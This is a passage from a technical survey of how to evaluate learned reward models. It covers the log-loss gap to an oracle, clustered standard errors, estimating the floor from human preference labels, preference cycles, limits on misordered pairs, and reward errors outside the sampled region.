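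In the example, most of the remainder of 0.0088 comes from margins that are wrong by different factors on different pairs, so it does not measure misordering. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) shows that for some models a single factor leaves errors in the probabilities even when it is fitted with knowledge of the true label distribution. A more flexible correction replaces b with a curve that maps each predicted probability to a new one without changing their order. Such a curve can turn 0.85 into 0.90 and 0.75 into 0.70, which corrects pairs 1 and 2 completely. Correcting pair 3 would mean turning 0.48 into 0.55. Because which item comes first in a pair is arbitrary, the curve would also have to turn 0.52 into 0.45, which would reverse the order. The closest it can get for pair 3 is 0.50, which leaves a gap of 0.0017.

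Charpentier and Fernandes Machado go further and allow any function of the model's prediction, including ones that change the order. The remaining loss is information loss, which occurs when the model gives two pairs the same probability although the oracle's probabilities for them differ. No recalibration can repair this, because the model's output does not distinguish the pairs. Berta and colleagues caution that more flexible corrections need more data, since they can fit the noise in the labels.

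### Pairs that come in groups

The standard errors so far assume that each pair is drawn independently. This is often false, because many pairs in a test set share a prompt, an item or a recording. If the model scores one answer too high or too low, its errors on all the pairs that contain this answer are correlated, so 50 such pairs provide less information than 50 unrelated ones.

Miller adapts clustered standard errors from the social sciences. To calculate the gap's standard error, we subtract the overall mean from each pair's difference and add up the results within each group. We then square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of pairs. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error of a language model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error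 rose by only a tenth.

Correlation within groups of pairs can affect the standard error of the average KL much more than that of the paired difference. A simulated oracle draws each label separately, so the label noise in the paired difference is independent even within a group, and only the underlying KL values can be correlated. In the example, label noise makes up nearly all of the paired difference's variance. Suppose a test set has 300 pairs per prompt, and all the pairs from one prompt have the same KL. The standard error of the paired difference would increase by about 3%, but that of the average KL would increase 17-fold, from 0.00006 to 0.001. The average KL would still be more precise than the paired difference, but its unadjusted standard error would be far too small. Adding prompts would improve its precision much more than adding pairs for the same prompts.

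Sometimes the groups overlap, because A is compared with B and B with C. Each program in Lee and colleagues' data belongs to one task, so they handled the overlap with a bootstrap that draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recomputes the average each time and measures how much it varies. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, also resamples whole clusters. Lee and colleagues had only 26 tasks, and with so few groups the bootstrap gives a rough margin of error, even if the groups contain many thousands of pairs.

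### Using one test set many times

Selecting a model on the test set makes its gap look smaller than it is. Suppose eight saved versions of a reward model all have a true gap of 0.0090, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 0.0042. The lowest of the eight estimates will on average be about 0.003, which is 1.42 standard errors below the true gap. In practice, all the versions are scored on the same labels, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, though not zero.

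Lee and colleagues selected the model version on 250 development pairs and fitted the temperature on different data. They kept the final test pairs separate and scored them only twice, once with the full input and once with part of it removed.

Comparing many models on one test set can also produce false alarms. If all the models are equally good, 20 comparisons with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce one apparent difference on average. *evalci* adjusts for every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might not report. One of its two methods, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

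A fresh test set is easy to make with a simulated oracle, so there is little reason to report a final gap on pairs used to choose the model. The fresh set should contain new pairs as well as new labels. Relabelling the old pairs removes the effect of chance in the original labels, but a model chosen because it happened to do well on those pairs would still have an advantage on them.

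## Estimating the floor when people supply the labels

A reward model's log loss on human labels is easy to compute, but the floor depends on the exact probability that a person will prefer one chatbot answer to another, which nobody knows. Researchers therefore have to estimate the floor, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in the gap.

The expected gap is never negative, so the lowest held-out loss reached so far is an upper limit on the floor, apart from sampling error. A lower limit is harder to find, and without one, a loss of 0.57 could come from a nearly perfect model or a poor one.

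### Repeated labels on the same pair

The most direct method is to have several people label each pair and treat the share who chose A as the probability of A. The naive estimate of the floor is the entropy of this share, averaged over all pairs, but it is biased low. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on every pair, so that the floor is 0.500 nats. With three labels per pair, all three agree on 52% of pairs, and the naive estimate for those pairs is zero. The others split two to one, which has an entropy of 0.637. The average is 0.306, so a perfect reward model would appear to have a gap of 0.195.

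Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain that the bias arises because entropy is a concave function. Shares that scatter around the true probability have a lower average entropy than the true probability itself. The simplest remedy, the Miller-Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/2N, where K is the number of possible labels and N the number of observations. For a comparison K is 2, so the correction is 1/2N per pair. In the example it removes most of the bias:

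| Labels per pair | Naive estimate | With the correction | True floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.472 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.472 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.500 |

The correction overshoots when people nearly always agree. If 99% of people prefer A, the true entropy is 0.056, but the corrected estimate from three labels is 0.186. Arora and colleagues found that more elaborate estimators usually beat the naive one on word frequencies. Their ranking may not apply to comparisons, which have two possible outcomes rather than the thousands of words in a language.

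The choice of estimator can decide the conclusion when each item has few labels. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a data set in which an average of 3.4 people had labelled the emotion in each text. Estimates of the lowest achievable error rate for seven classes ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the estimator. Estimates of the share of a classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

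Inoshita also divides each text's annotators into two groups, estimates the probabilities from one group and tests them on the other. For log loss, this kind of split overestimates the floor on average, whereas the naive method underestimates it. Suppose we predict each pair's third label from the first two, giving A a probability of (k + 1)/4 if k of the two people chose A. Like any prediction, this one has an expected loss no lower than the floor. In the 80% example its expected loss is 0.593, so the floor lies between the naive estimate of 0.306 and 0.593.

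Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which Inoshita tries to remove by estimating how often each annotator answers at random. Removing it would be a mistake when the gap is measured on the original labels, because careless answers are as unpredictable as differences in taste and belong in the floor. It makes sense only when estimating how well a model could predict people's considered judgments.

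Annotators can also estimate the split directly. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024, *Beyond the Binary*) asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs, and averaged their estimates. An estimate contains more information than a vote, but its accuracy depends on how well annotators know other people's tastes. If they guess too close to five out of ten, the estimated floor will be too high.

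### Agreement between annotators

Two labels per pair are enough to put fairly tight limits on the floor. On a pair where a share p of people prefers A, two randomly chosen annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Let D be the average of this over all pairs. For a given D, the floor is highest if p is the same on every pair, and lowest if some pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips. The lower limit is

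2 ln 2 × D ≈ 1.386 D.

In the 80% example, the annotators disagree on 32% of pairs, so the floor is between 0.444 and 0.500. The calculation assumes the two labels are independent draws from the same population. If annotators discuss their answers, or one person labels a pair twice and remembers the first answer, D will be too small.

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. In the example, two annotators agree on 68% of pairs, but a model that always predicts the more popular item matches 80% of individual labels. Inoshita cites simulations by Richie and colleagues (2022) that show the same thing.

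An error rate gives much looser limits on the floor than a disagreement rate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) gives an unbiased estimate of the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, using labels that express uncertainty. If that rate is 20%, the floor could be anywhere from 0.277 to 0.500 nats. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated labellers with error rates from 5% to 38%, which it considers realistic for people. The corresponding floors run from 0.07 to 0.66 nats, almost the whole range between perfect predictability and coin flips. A typical human error rate taken from other studies therefore does little to narrow down the floor of a particular data set.

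### The asymptote of a scaling curve

Researchers who train on increasing amounts of data can fit a curve such as

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α)

to the held-out losses, where N is the number of training comparisons. E is the loss that the curve approaches as N grows, and it is tempting to treat it as the floor.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the loss is 0.650 after 1,000 comparisons, 0.575 after 10,000 and 0.538 after 100,000. Calling these a, b and c, the curve that passes through all three has

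E = (ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b) = 0.502.

E would fall to 0.475 if the middle loss were 0.580 and rise to 0.517 if it were 0.570. The extrapolation also assumes that the loss keeps following the same curve far beyond the largest training set.

E is the loss that this kind of model approaches with unlimited data. Even if the fit is perfect, E is only an upper limit on the floor, because it also includes any part of the gap that more data cannot remove.

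### Too little learning or the wrong formula

A gap can remain because the model has not yet learned how people choose, or because no reward function can reproduce their choices under the formula that turns rewards into probabilities. If L_best is the lowest expected loss that any reward function can reach under that formula, then

gap = (L − L_best) + (L_best − floor).

More data and better training reduce the first difference. Reducing the second, which statisticians call misspecification, requires a different formula.

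*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* separates the two by using a known reward to compare formulas. Its participants learned a delivery game in which a van earns 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and gets a small penalty for each move. They then chose between pairs of short clips. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

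The usual formula compares the sums of the rewards in the two clips. The alternative compares their regret, which measures how far the van's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. If V is the most reward obtainable from a given position, then in this game

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

Suppose a van loses one point for each move. One clip shows two moves towards the destination, and another shows two moves away from it. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the van in the second clip wastes two moves and needs two more to get back to where it started. The regret formula therefore predicts that people will more often prefer the first clip.

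Both formulas used the true reward, and the researchers fitted only a scale factor to the choices. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, the log losses were:

| Formula | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Since there was almost nothing to learn, the difference of 0.05 between the last two comes from the formula, and more labels would not remove it. People also preferred clips that improved the van's position when the difference in summed reward was held constant, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. Such a dependence shows that a formula omits something that affects people's preferences, whatever the floor is.

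A flexible reward model could hide the problem by learning, for each move, the true reward plus the change in V. When the summed-reward formula adds these up over a clip, the intermediate values of V cancel and the total is minus the regret. The model would then reach a loss of 0.57, but its rewards would not be the ones that people had learned.

The experiment does not show how low the floor is. People may have been more predictable than the regret formula assumes, in which case the remaining gap could be large. Part of the 0.57 is unavoidable, because the researchers counted each answer of "same" as half a choice for each clip, and the loss on such an answer is at least 0.693 nats.

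### Changing how people label

Researchers can also keep the formula fixed and try to make people's choices fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a similar delivery game. The study again used the true reward, so a lower log loss under a given formula meant that people's choices followed that formula more closely.

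In one experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's summed reward or its regret while people made their choices. Both displays significantly lowered the loss under the corresponding formula, compared with a control group that saw neither number. Training people to calculate the quantity themselves also lowered the loss, with ten people in each group. When people then labeled clips from a different game, those trained on summed reward still followed that formula more closely than an untrained control group did. Training on regret had no significant effect in the new game, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Even so, the regret formula fitted the untrained group's choices better than the summed-reward formula fitted the choices of people trained on summed reward.

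Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not produce a significant shift towards regret. These groups had only nine people each, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

The loss may be lower in these experiments because people switched to the intended formula, which reduces misspecification, or because they became more consistent, which lowers the floor. Displaying a number beside each clip could easily do both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the rules of the game the same within each comparison, so the floor of a human data set depends on the instructions and the labelling screen as well as on the items. An estimate from one labelling project may therefore not apply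 to another.

### Cycles and disagreement between people

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds of A over B, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the reward of A minus the reward of B. If we go from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel, so the three log odds sum to zero. Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared items, some reward function fits all the probabilities exactly.

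Disagreement between annotators can break this condition even if each annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single reward function does best by rating all three answers equally, which gives a log loss of 0.693. The entropy of the labels is 0.637, so a gap of 0.057 remains however much data the model is trained on. A model given each annotator's group could predict every label, so its floor would be zero.

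Xing derives a general estimate of the smallest gap that cyclic preferences allow. Subtracting the best-fitting reward differences from the log odds leaves a cyclic part that no reward can represent. When the probabilities are close to one half, the smallest possible KL divergence, and therefore the smallest possible gap, is about one eighth of the average square of this cyclic part. In the example, this gives 0.693²/8 = 0.060, close to the exact value of 0.057.

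Cycles can also arise because people notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the log odds are the reward difference multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus a default tendency such as a preference for a familiar format. For example, suppose A is truly better than B and B is better than C, but C's flaw is obvious only beside B. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited data from these three pairs ranks B above A, because B's frequent wins over C raise its reward. The fitted reward's log loss is about 0.04 nats above the oracle's.

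This kind of misspecification is hard to diagnose from choices alone. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that people cannot see the difference. Xing proves that comparison probabilities cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies without further assumptions.

Xing looked for cycles in real data using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs of chatbots left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per chatbot was correct. A difference this large would occur in less than 1% of such simulations. Using a single score per chatbot increased the log loss only slightly, by 0.0034 bits (0.0024 nats) per comparison. A rough correction for sampling noise reduces the increase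 to about 0.0009 nats.

That is much smaller than the 0.05 nats between the two formulas in the delivery game. However, Xing gave each chatbot one score for all its answers, whereas a reward model scores every answer separately. Averaging over prompts and voters can create cycles or hide cycles among individual answers. The evidence for cycles was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side.

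Padmakumar and colleagues compared a widely downloaded reward model's probabilities with their annotators' estimates of how people would split. For prompts with a single correct answer, the correlation was 0.80, and the two differed by 16 percentage points on average. For prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation was 0.57 and the average difference was 26 points. Disagreement among people cannot by itself explain the larger difference, because a perfect model would predict an even split whenever people were evenly split. If the annotators' estimates were accurate, the model fell short of the preference oracle on these prompts.

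### Flat loss on subjective test sets

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss of reward models changes with scale. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and computed the log loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

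On three adversarial sets, where the worse answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question, the loss fell steadily with more training data for every model size. On six objective sets, covering tasks such as mathematics and programming, the largest model's loss also fell throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these sets and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. On three subjective sets, labelled by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

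Wang and colleagues suspect that the curve is flat because their models and the labellers judged style differently, though a model that had reached the floor would also produce a flat curve. Their larger models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and the AI system that labelled the subjective sets seemed to favour longer or more elaborate answers. The training and test labels also came from different populations, so even with unlimited StackExchange data, the loss on a subjective set would approach the floor plus a penalty for that difference.

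The floor is the same for every model tested on the same labels, so the rising curves must reflect a growing gap. The gap could grow without any change in the ordering if the models became more confident about preferences that the test labellers did not share.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of style by combining the reward margin with four features of the answers: their length and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose the weights that minimised the loss on the test labels. The adjustment lowered the loss substantially on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 sets, especially for larger models and longer training, so the unadjusted losses on those sets were still above the floor. Fitting the weights on the test labels exaggerates the improvement, but with so few weights the effect should be small on a large test set.

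On the set from trained annotators, the style adjustment made little difference. The flat curve on that set could mean that the models had reached the floor, or that they and the annotators differed in some other way. Style also did not explain why more training data did not help on the subjective sets, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

The falling curves give no information about the floor of human preferences. On the objective sets, the preferred answer is the one that passed a check against a known solution or a set of tests, so the labels have a floor close to zero and almost all of the remaining loss is gap. Two independent votes on each pair in the subjective sets would bound their floor, and the bounds could be compared directly with the largest model's loss.

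## What a small gap says about ordering among sampled pairs

If the expected gap is zero, the learned reward gives almost every sampled pair the same probability as the oracle, so it also puts the two items in the same order. In practice the gap is positive, and its size limits how many sampled pairs can be in the wrong order, but we can't tell from it whether any are.

### Low loss with the wrong order, high loss with the right one

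In the earlier example with three pairs, the reversed pair 3 adds less to the gap than the correctly ordered pair 1. The gap in log loss depends on how far the model's probability is from the oracle's, with no extra penalty when the two fall on opposite sides of one half.

A model can even reverse the oracle's ordering of every pair and still have a tiny gap. Suppose the oracle prefers one item of each pair with probability 0.51 and the model gives that item 0.49. The gap is 0.0008 nats, and detecting it would take about 20,000 sampled labels.

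Conversely, a reward model can order every pair correctly and still have a high loss because its scale is wrong. If the oracle picks the better item of each pair 75% of the time, a reward model that triples every oracle margin has a log loss of 0.860, which is worse than a coin flip, and a gap of 0.298. In the Atari game Enduro, a learned reward was useful even though its loss was more than four times the floor.

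### The most accuracy a gap can cost

Accuracy is the share of labels that agree with the model's ordering. Because the oracle samples its labels, even its own ordering has an accuracy below 100%, so the learned reward should be judged by how far its accuracy falls below the oracle's.

Take a pair in which the oracle picks A with a probability p above one half, while the learned reward gives A a probability q below one half. Choosing A would match the label with probability p, and choosing B matches it with probability 1 − p. The reversal therefore costs 2p − 1 in accuracy, and since q is below one half,

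2p − 1 ≤ 2(p − q).

Pinsker's inequality relates the difference between two probabilities to their KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

To prove it for two outcomes, hold p fixed and subtract the right side from the left. The slope of this difference as q changes is

(q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4].

The bracket is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most one quarter. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, so it is never negative.

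Together, the two inequalities show that the accuracy lost on a reversed pair is at most √(2 KL). A correctly ordered pair loses nothing, so the limit holds there too. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, which gives a limit for the whole test distribution:

accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × gap).

Lee and colleagues prove the same result for a model that chooses among any number of candidates. A gap of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 14 percentage points, and a gap of 0.001 allows up to 4.5. The gap must be no more than 0.00005 to guarantee a loss of at most one point.

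When the gap is small, a model can lose almost as much accuracy as the limit allows. If the oracle prefers one item of every pair with probability 0.57 and the model gives the other item a probability just over 0.5, the gap is just under 0.01 and the model's accuracy is 43% instead of 57%. Most models lose less than the limit. In the three-pair example, a gap of 0.0090 allows a loss of 13 points, but the model reverses only one pair, which is close to a tie, and loses 3.3 points.

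Conversions of this kind exist for many loss functions. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) describes how a transformation that depends on the loss function turns excess loss into an upper bound on excess classification error. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) adds that where such a transformation exists, the excess error must go to zero as the excess loss does. This justifies training on log loss even when only ordering matters, provided the gap can be brought close to zero.

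When the gap is larger, rescaling the rewards can often tighten the limit. Rescaling leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the limit can be calculated from the gap that remains after the best rescaling. This lowers the limit from 38 points to 13 for the doubled rewards in the three-pair example, and from 77 points to zero for the model that triples every margin.

The limit is of little use when the floor, the oracle's own log loss, is unknown, as it is for Lee and colleagues' program comparisons. Their trained model has a log loss of 0.433 after rescaling. If the floor were zero, the formula would allow the model's accuracy to be up to 93 percentage points below the oracle's. But the model is right on 79.4% of pairs, so its accuracy can be at most 20.6 points below the oracle's.

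The limit on lost accuracy is also weaker when we have to estimate the floor. In the example where 80% of people prefer the same item in every pair, we can infer from the rate of disagreement between annotators only that the floor is between 0.444 and 0.500. A model with a log loss of 0.526 could then have lost up to 41 points of accuracy, compared with 23 if we knew that the floor was 0.500.

### Reversals of weak and strong preferences

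The limit on accuracy doesn't distinguish between many reversals of near-ties and a few reversals of strong preferences. A sharper statement starts from the lowest gap that a single reversal can produce. The KL divergence grows as q moves away from p, so the cheapest way to reverse a pair is to put q just below one half. At one half the divergence is

ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

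is the entropy of the label. If a share f of all sampled pairs are reversed, and the oracle prefers the better item of each with probability s or more, then

f ≤ gap / (ln 2 − H(s)).

| Oracle's probability for the better item | True margin | Lowest cost of a reversal | Most pairs reversed at a gap of 0.01 | Most pairs reversed at a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or more | 0.20 | 0.005 | no limit | 20% |
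| 0.60 or more | 0.41 | 0.020 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 0.75 or more | 1.10 | 0.131 | 7.6% | 0.76% |
| 0.90 or more | 2.20 | 0.368 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 0.99 or more | 4.60 | 0.637 | 1.6% | 0.16% |

We can therefore infer almost nothing from a gap of 0.01 about how the model orders near-ties, but we can rule out frequent reversals of strong preferences. A model can't reach several of these limits at once, because all its errors add to the same gap. If it reverses 2.7% of pairs at a strength of 0.90, its probabilities must be almost exactly right on all the others.

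The percentages refer to all sampled pairs, which matters when strong preferences are rare. Suppose the oracle's probability is 0.90 on 2% of the pairs and close to one half on the rest. Reversing the order of all the strong pairs adds as little as 0.0074 to the gap, so a model with a gap of 0.01 could misorder all of them.

Noise in the oracle also weakens the limits. If an otherwise deterministic oracle flips 40% of its labels at random, its probability for the better item is 0.60 on every pair, however different the two rewards are. With a gap of 0.01, the reward model could put half of all pairs in the wrong order, including those with the largest differences in reward. The limit falls to 2.7% of pairs at a flip rate of 10%, and to 1.4% with no flips.

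Without noise, however, even a perfect ranking has a gap. The earlier ranking with margins of 2 has a gap of 0.127, from which we could conclude only that at most 18% of pairs are reversed.

These limits are useful for reading published results that report only average losses, and for human labels, where the true order of a pair is unknown but the floor can be estimated. An experimenter who has the true reward can count the reversed pairs directly instead.

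### Log-likelihood or accuracy as the target

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model needs accurate probabilities or only the right order. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) prefer log-likelihood. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, they developed a method for choosing which pairs of summaries people should compare, and evaluated it by mean log-likelihood on 50,719 held-out comparisons of Reddit post summaries.

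They argue that accuracy ignores the strength of preferences. If all annotators prefer the first summary, models that give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 are equally accurate, but their log losses are about 0.1 and 0.5. If only 70% of annotators prefer it, log loss is lowest for the model whose prediction is closest to 0.7, whereas accuracy is the same for predictions of 0.7 and 0.99.

Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton take the opposite view in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model used to pick good answers only has to be order-consistent, which means that for any two items A and B with learned reward r and true reward r*,

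(r(A) − r(B)) × (r*(A) − r*(B)) > 0.

This holds exactly when the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. They describe predicting accurate probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model is meant to do in addition to ordering, as "a potentially harder problem."

They propose an alternative that drops the pairwise formula. A classifier takes one answer, without its opponent, and predicts whether that answer won its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Suppose A is compared only with B and wins 75% of the time. The classifier's log-odds are 1.10 for A and −1.10 for B, so the margin is 2.20, twice the oracle's. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that margin into a 0.90 probability that A wins, which produces a gap of 0.092 even though the order is right. The gap can therefore make this kind of reward model look much worse than it is.

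Accuracy on noisy labels has a similar weakness, because its ceiling depends on the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that high agreement with the labels implies a mostly correct true order, but their theorem applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the labels. In their worked example, the true rewards of two answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution and annotators follow the logistic rule. Across four levels of annotator reliability and variety in the answers, the annotators label between 67.5% and 84.3% of pairs correctly. Even a perfect ordering would match no more labels than that, so the theorem would not apply to it. The square-root limit does apply, because it compares the model with the oracle instead of with 100%.

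Melo and colleagues support their choice of log-likelihood with a small simulation. Prompts and answers are numbers between 0 and 1, the true reward is highest when the two add up to 1, and a Bradley-Terry oracle supplies the labels. They trained reward models on increasing numbers of comparisons, used each model for best-of-n selection, and measured how often the true reward favoured the selected answer over an ordinary one. This win rate rose closely in line with held-out log-likelihood.

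The simulation doesn't show that preference strength matters, since best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. More training data improved both the probabilities and the order, so accuracy might have tracked the win rate as well as log loss did. Separating log loss from accuracy would require comparing models whose scores differ in scale but not in order, and best-of-n selection would pick the same responses with each of those models.

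### When the order is enough

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the result of best-of-n selection depends only on how the scores rank the responses within each prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton are right that order is enough for this use.

The order at the top matters most, however. If u is an answer's position in the ranking by learned reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the position of the winner among n answers has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. With 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the learned ranking. Gui and colleagues point out that standard measures average over all ranks and can miss a defect at the top.

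Such a defect can have little effect on the gap. Suppose 99% of the answers to a prompt are equally good and 1% have a flaw, and the oracle prefers a good answer to a flawed one 75% of the time. The reward model misses the flaw and scores the flawed answers 0.1 higher than the others. Only 2% of random pairs contain one answer of each kind, so the gap is 0.003 nats and the model loses one percentage point of accuracy. But best-of-64 selection returns a flawed answer whenever the 64 include at least one, which happens 47% of the time. All of these answers are in the sampled region, so any problems outside it are additional.

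### When the order is not enough

Ordering pairs correctly is not enough to get a high average reward when outcomes are uncertain. Lee and colleagues compare two programs. One always scores 0.6, and the other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins 51% of comparisons but averages only 0.31. A model that predicts the winner as well as possible has a gap of zero, yet it selects the second program.

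Scoring the outcomes instead of predicting the winner solves this only if the scores are accurate. A learned reward of 0, 0.1 and 1 for outcomes that are truly worth 0, 0.6 and 0.61 puts them in the right order. But its average is 0.1 for the first program and 0.51 for the second, so it also leads to the wrong choice.

Adding up rewards over time causes the same problem. Suppose one path has three steps worth 1 each, and another has one step worth 2 and two worth nothing. The first path has the higher total, 3 to 2. Squaring the reward of every step keeps the steps in the same order, but the totals become 3 and 4, so the second path now ranks higher.

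*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether a kind of data is sufficient for a particular use. The data are sufficient if every reward function that would produce the same data as the true one, even in unlimited amounts, leads to the same result in that use. Deterministic labels on single moments are sufficient for picking the best moment, but the squared rewards show that they are not sufficient for picking the best path.

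The test also shows that some uses of a reward still work when the order of clips changes. A policy that maximises the total reward stays the same if we multiply all rewards by a positive constant. It also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the agent's position to each reward. In the delivery game, adding the change in V, the most reward obtainable from a position, gave different sums to clips that had equal sums before, but the best route stayed the same. But if a policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend exponentially on how good the actions are, doubling all rewards makes it pick the best action more often, so the scale of the rewards must also be right.

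Training a chatbot also involves averaging, because one model has to answer many different prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second improves the style of the answers to the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 units and each style improvement is worth 0.2. They prove that no algorithm can always find the best model if it knows only which answer is preferred in each pair.

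Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns labels that give only the order of two answers, whereas sampled labels also carry evidence about the size of the difference. They reply that real data sets usually contain one label per pair, although a reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. Their other objection is harder to answer. People would almost always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and almost always prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. They choose about as consistently in both cases, but the second difference matters much more. The preference strength that Melo and colleagues want to respect measures this consistency, so a model that predicts it perfectly may still misjudge how much a difference matters.

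Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is expected, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts. The amounts were also hypothetical, since annotators did not have to pay them.

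Even if the oracle follows the Bradley-Terry formula and its rewards measure what matters, a small gap leaves large margins uncertain. Sun, Shen and Ton show that an error in a predicted probability produces an error in the margin roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. The factor is 4 for an even split and about 100 at a probability of 0.99. In the earlier example, where the oracle's probability was 0.999 and the model's was 0.99, the gap was only 0.0067, but the true margin is 6.9 and the model's is 4.6. For strong preferences, a small gap is good evidence about the order but poor evidence about the size of the difference, and the reverse is true for near-ties.

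The gap also doesn't limit how much reward a reversal can lose. The minimum excess log loss from reversing a pair rises toward a limit of ln 2 as the true margin grows. If a model reverses one pair in a thousand by very slightly preferring the worse item, this adds about 0.0007 nats to the gap whether the better item's reward is 10 units higher or 1,000. Choosing the item the model scores higher in each pair then loses an average of 0.01 units of reward per choice in the first case and 1 unit in the second.

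## Why a near-zero gap can hide a wrong reward outside the sampled region

The limits on reversed pairs apply only to pairs like those in the test set, because the expected gap is an average,

gap = Σ μ(pair) × KL(pair),

where μ(pair) is the probability that the data-collection process produces that pair. A pair with μ = 0 contributes nothing, so two reward functions with the same margins on every pair that the process can produce have the same gap, even if they disagree completely about other pairs.

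More data from the same source cannot distinguish the correct reward from one that is wrong only outside the sampled region. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training on unlimited comparisons recovers the oracle's probabilities if some reward function fits them. Their theorem covers only pairs that the sampling process produces.

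### A target with samples on one side

Suppose the items are positions on a line and the true reward is r*(x) = −5|x|, where |x| is the distance from a target at 0. All the sampled positions lie between 0 and 1. The learned reward, r(x) = −5x, uses the signed position instead of the distance. The two functions are identical between 0 and 1, so the gap is exactly zero.

| Position | True reward | Learned reward |
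|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −5 | 5 |

The oracle prefers the target to position −1 with probability σ(5) = 0.993, but the learned reward assigns that probability to the opposite preference. A robot that maximised the learned reward and could move anywhere between −1 and 1 would go to −1, where the true reward is at its minimum for that range. If the robot could reach −10, it would go there instead and receive a true reward of −50.

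The rewards −5x and −5|x| fit the comparisons equally well, so nothing went wrong in training. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

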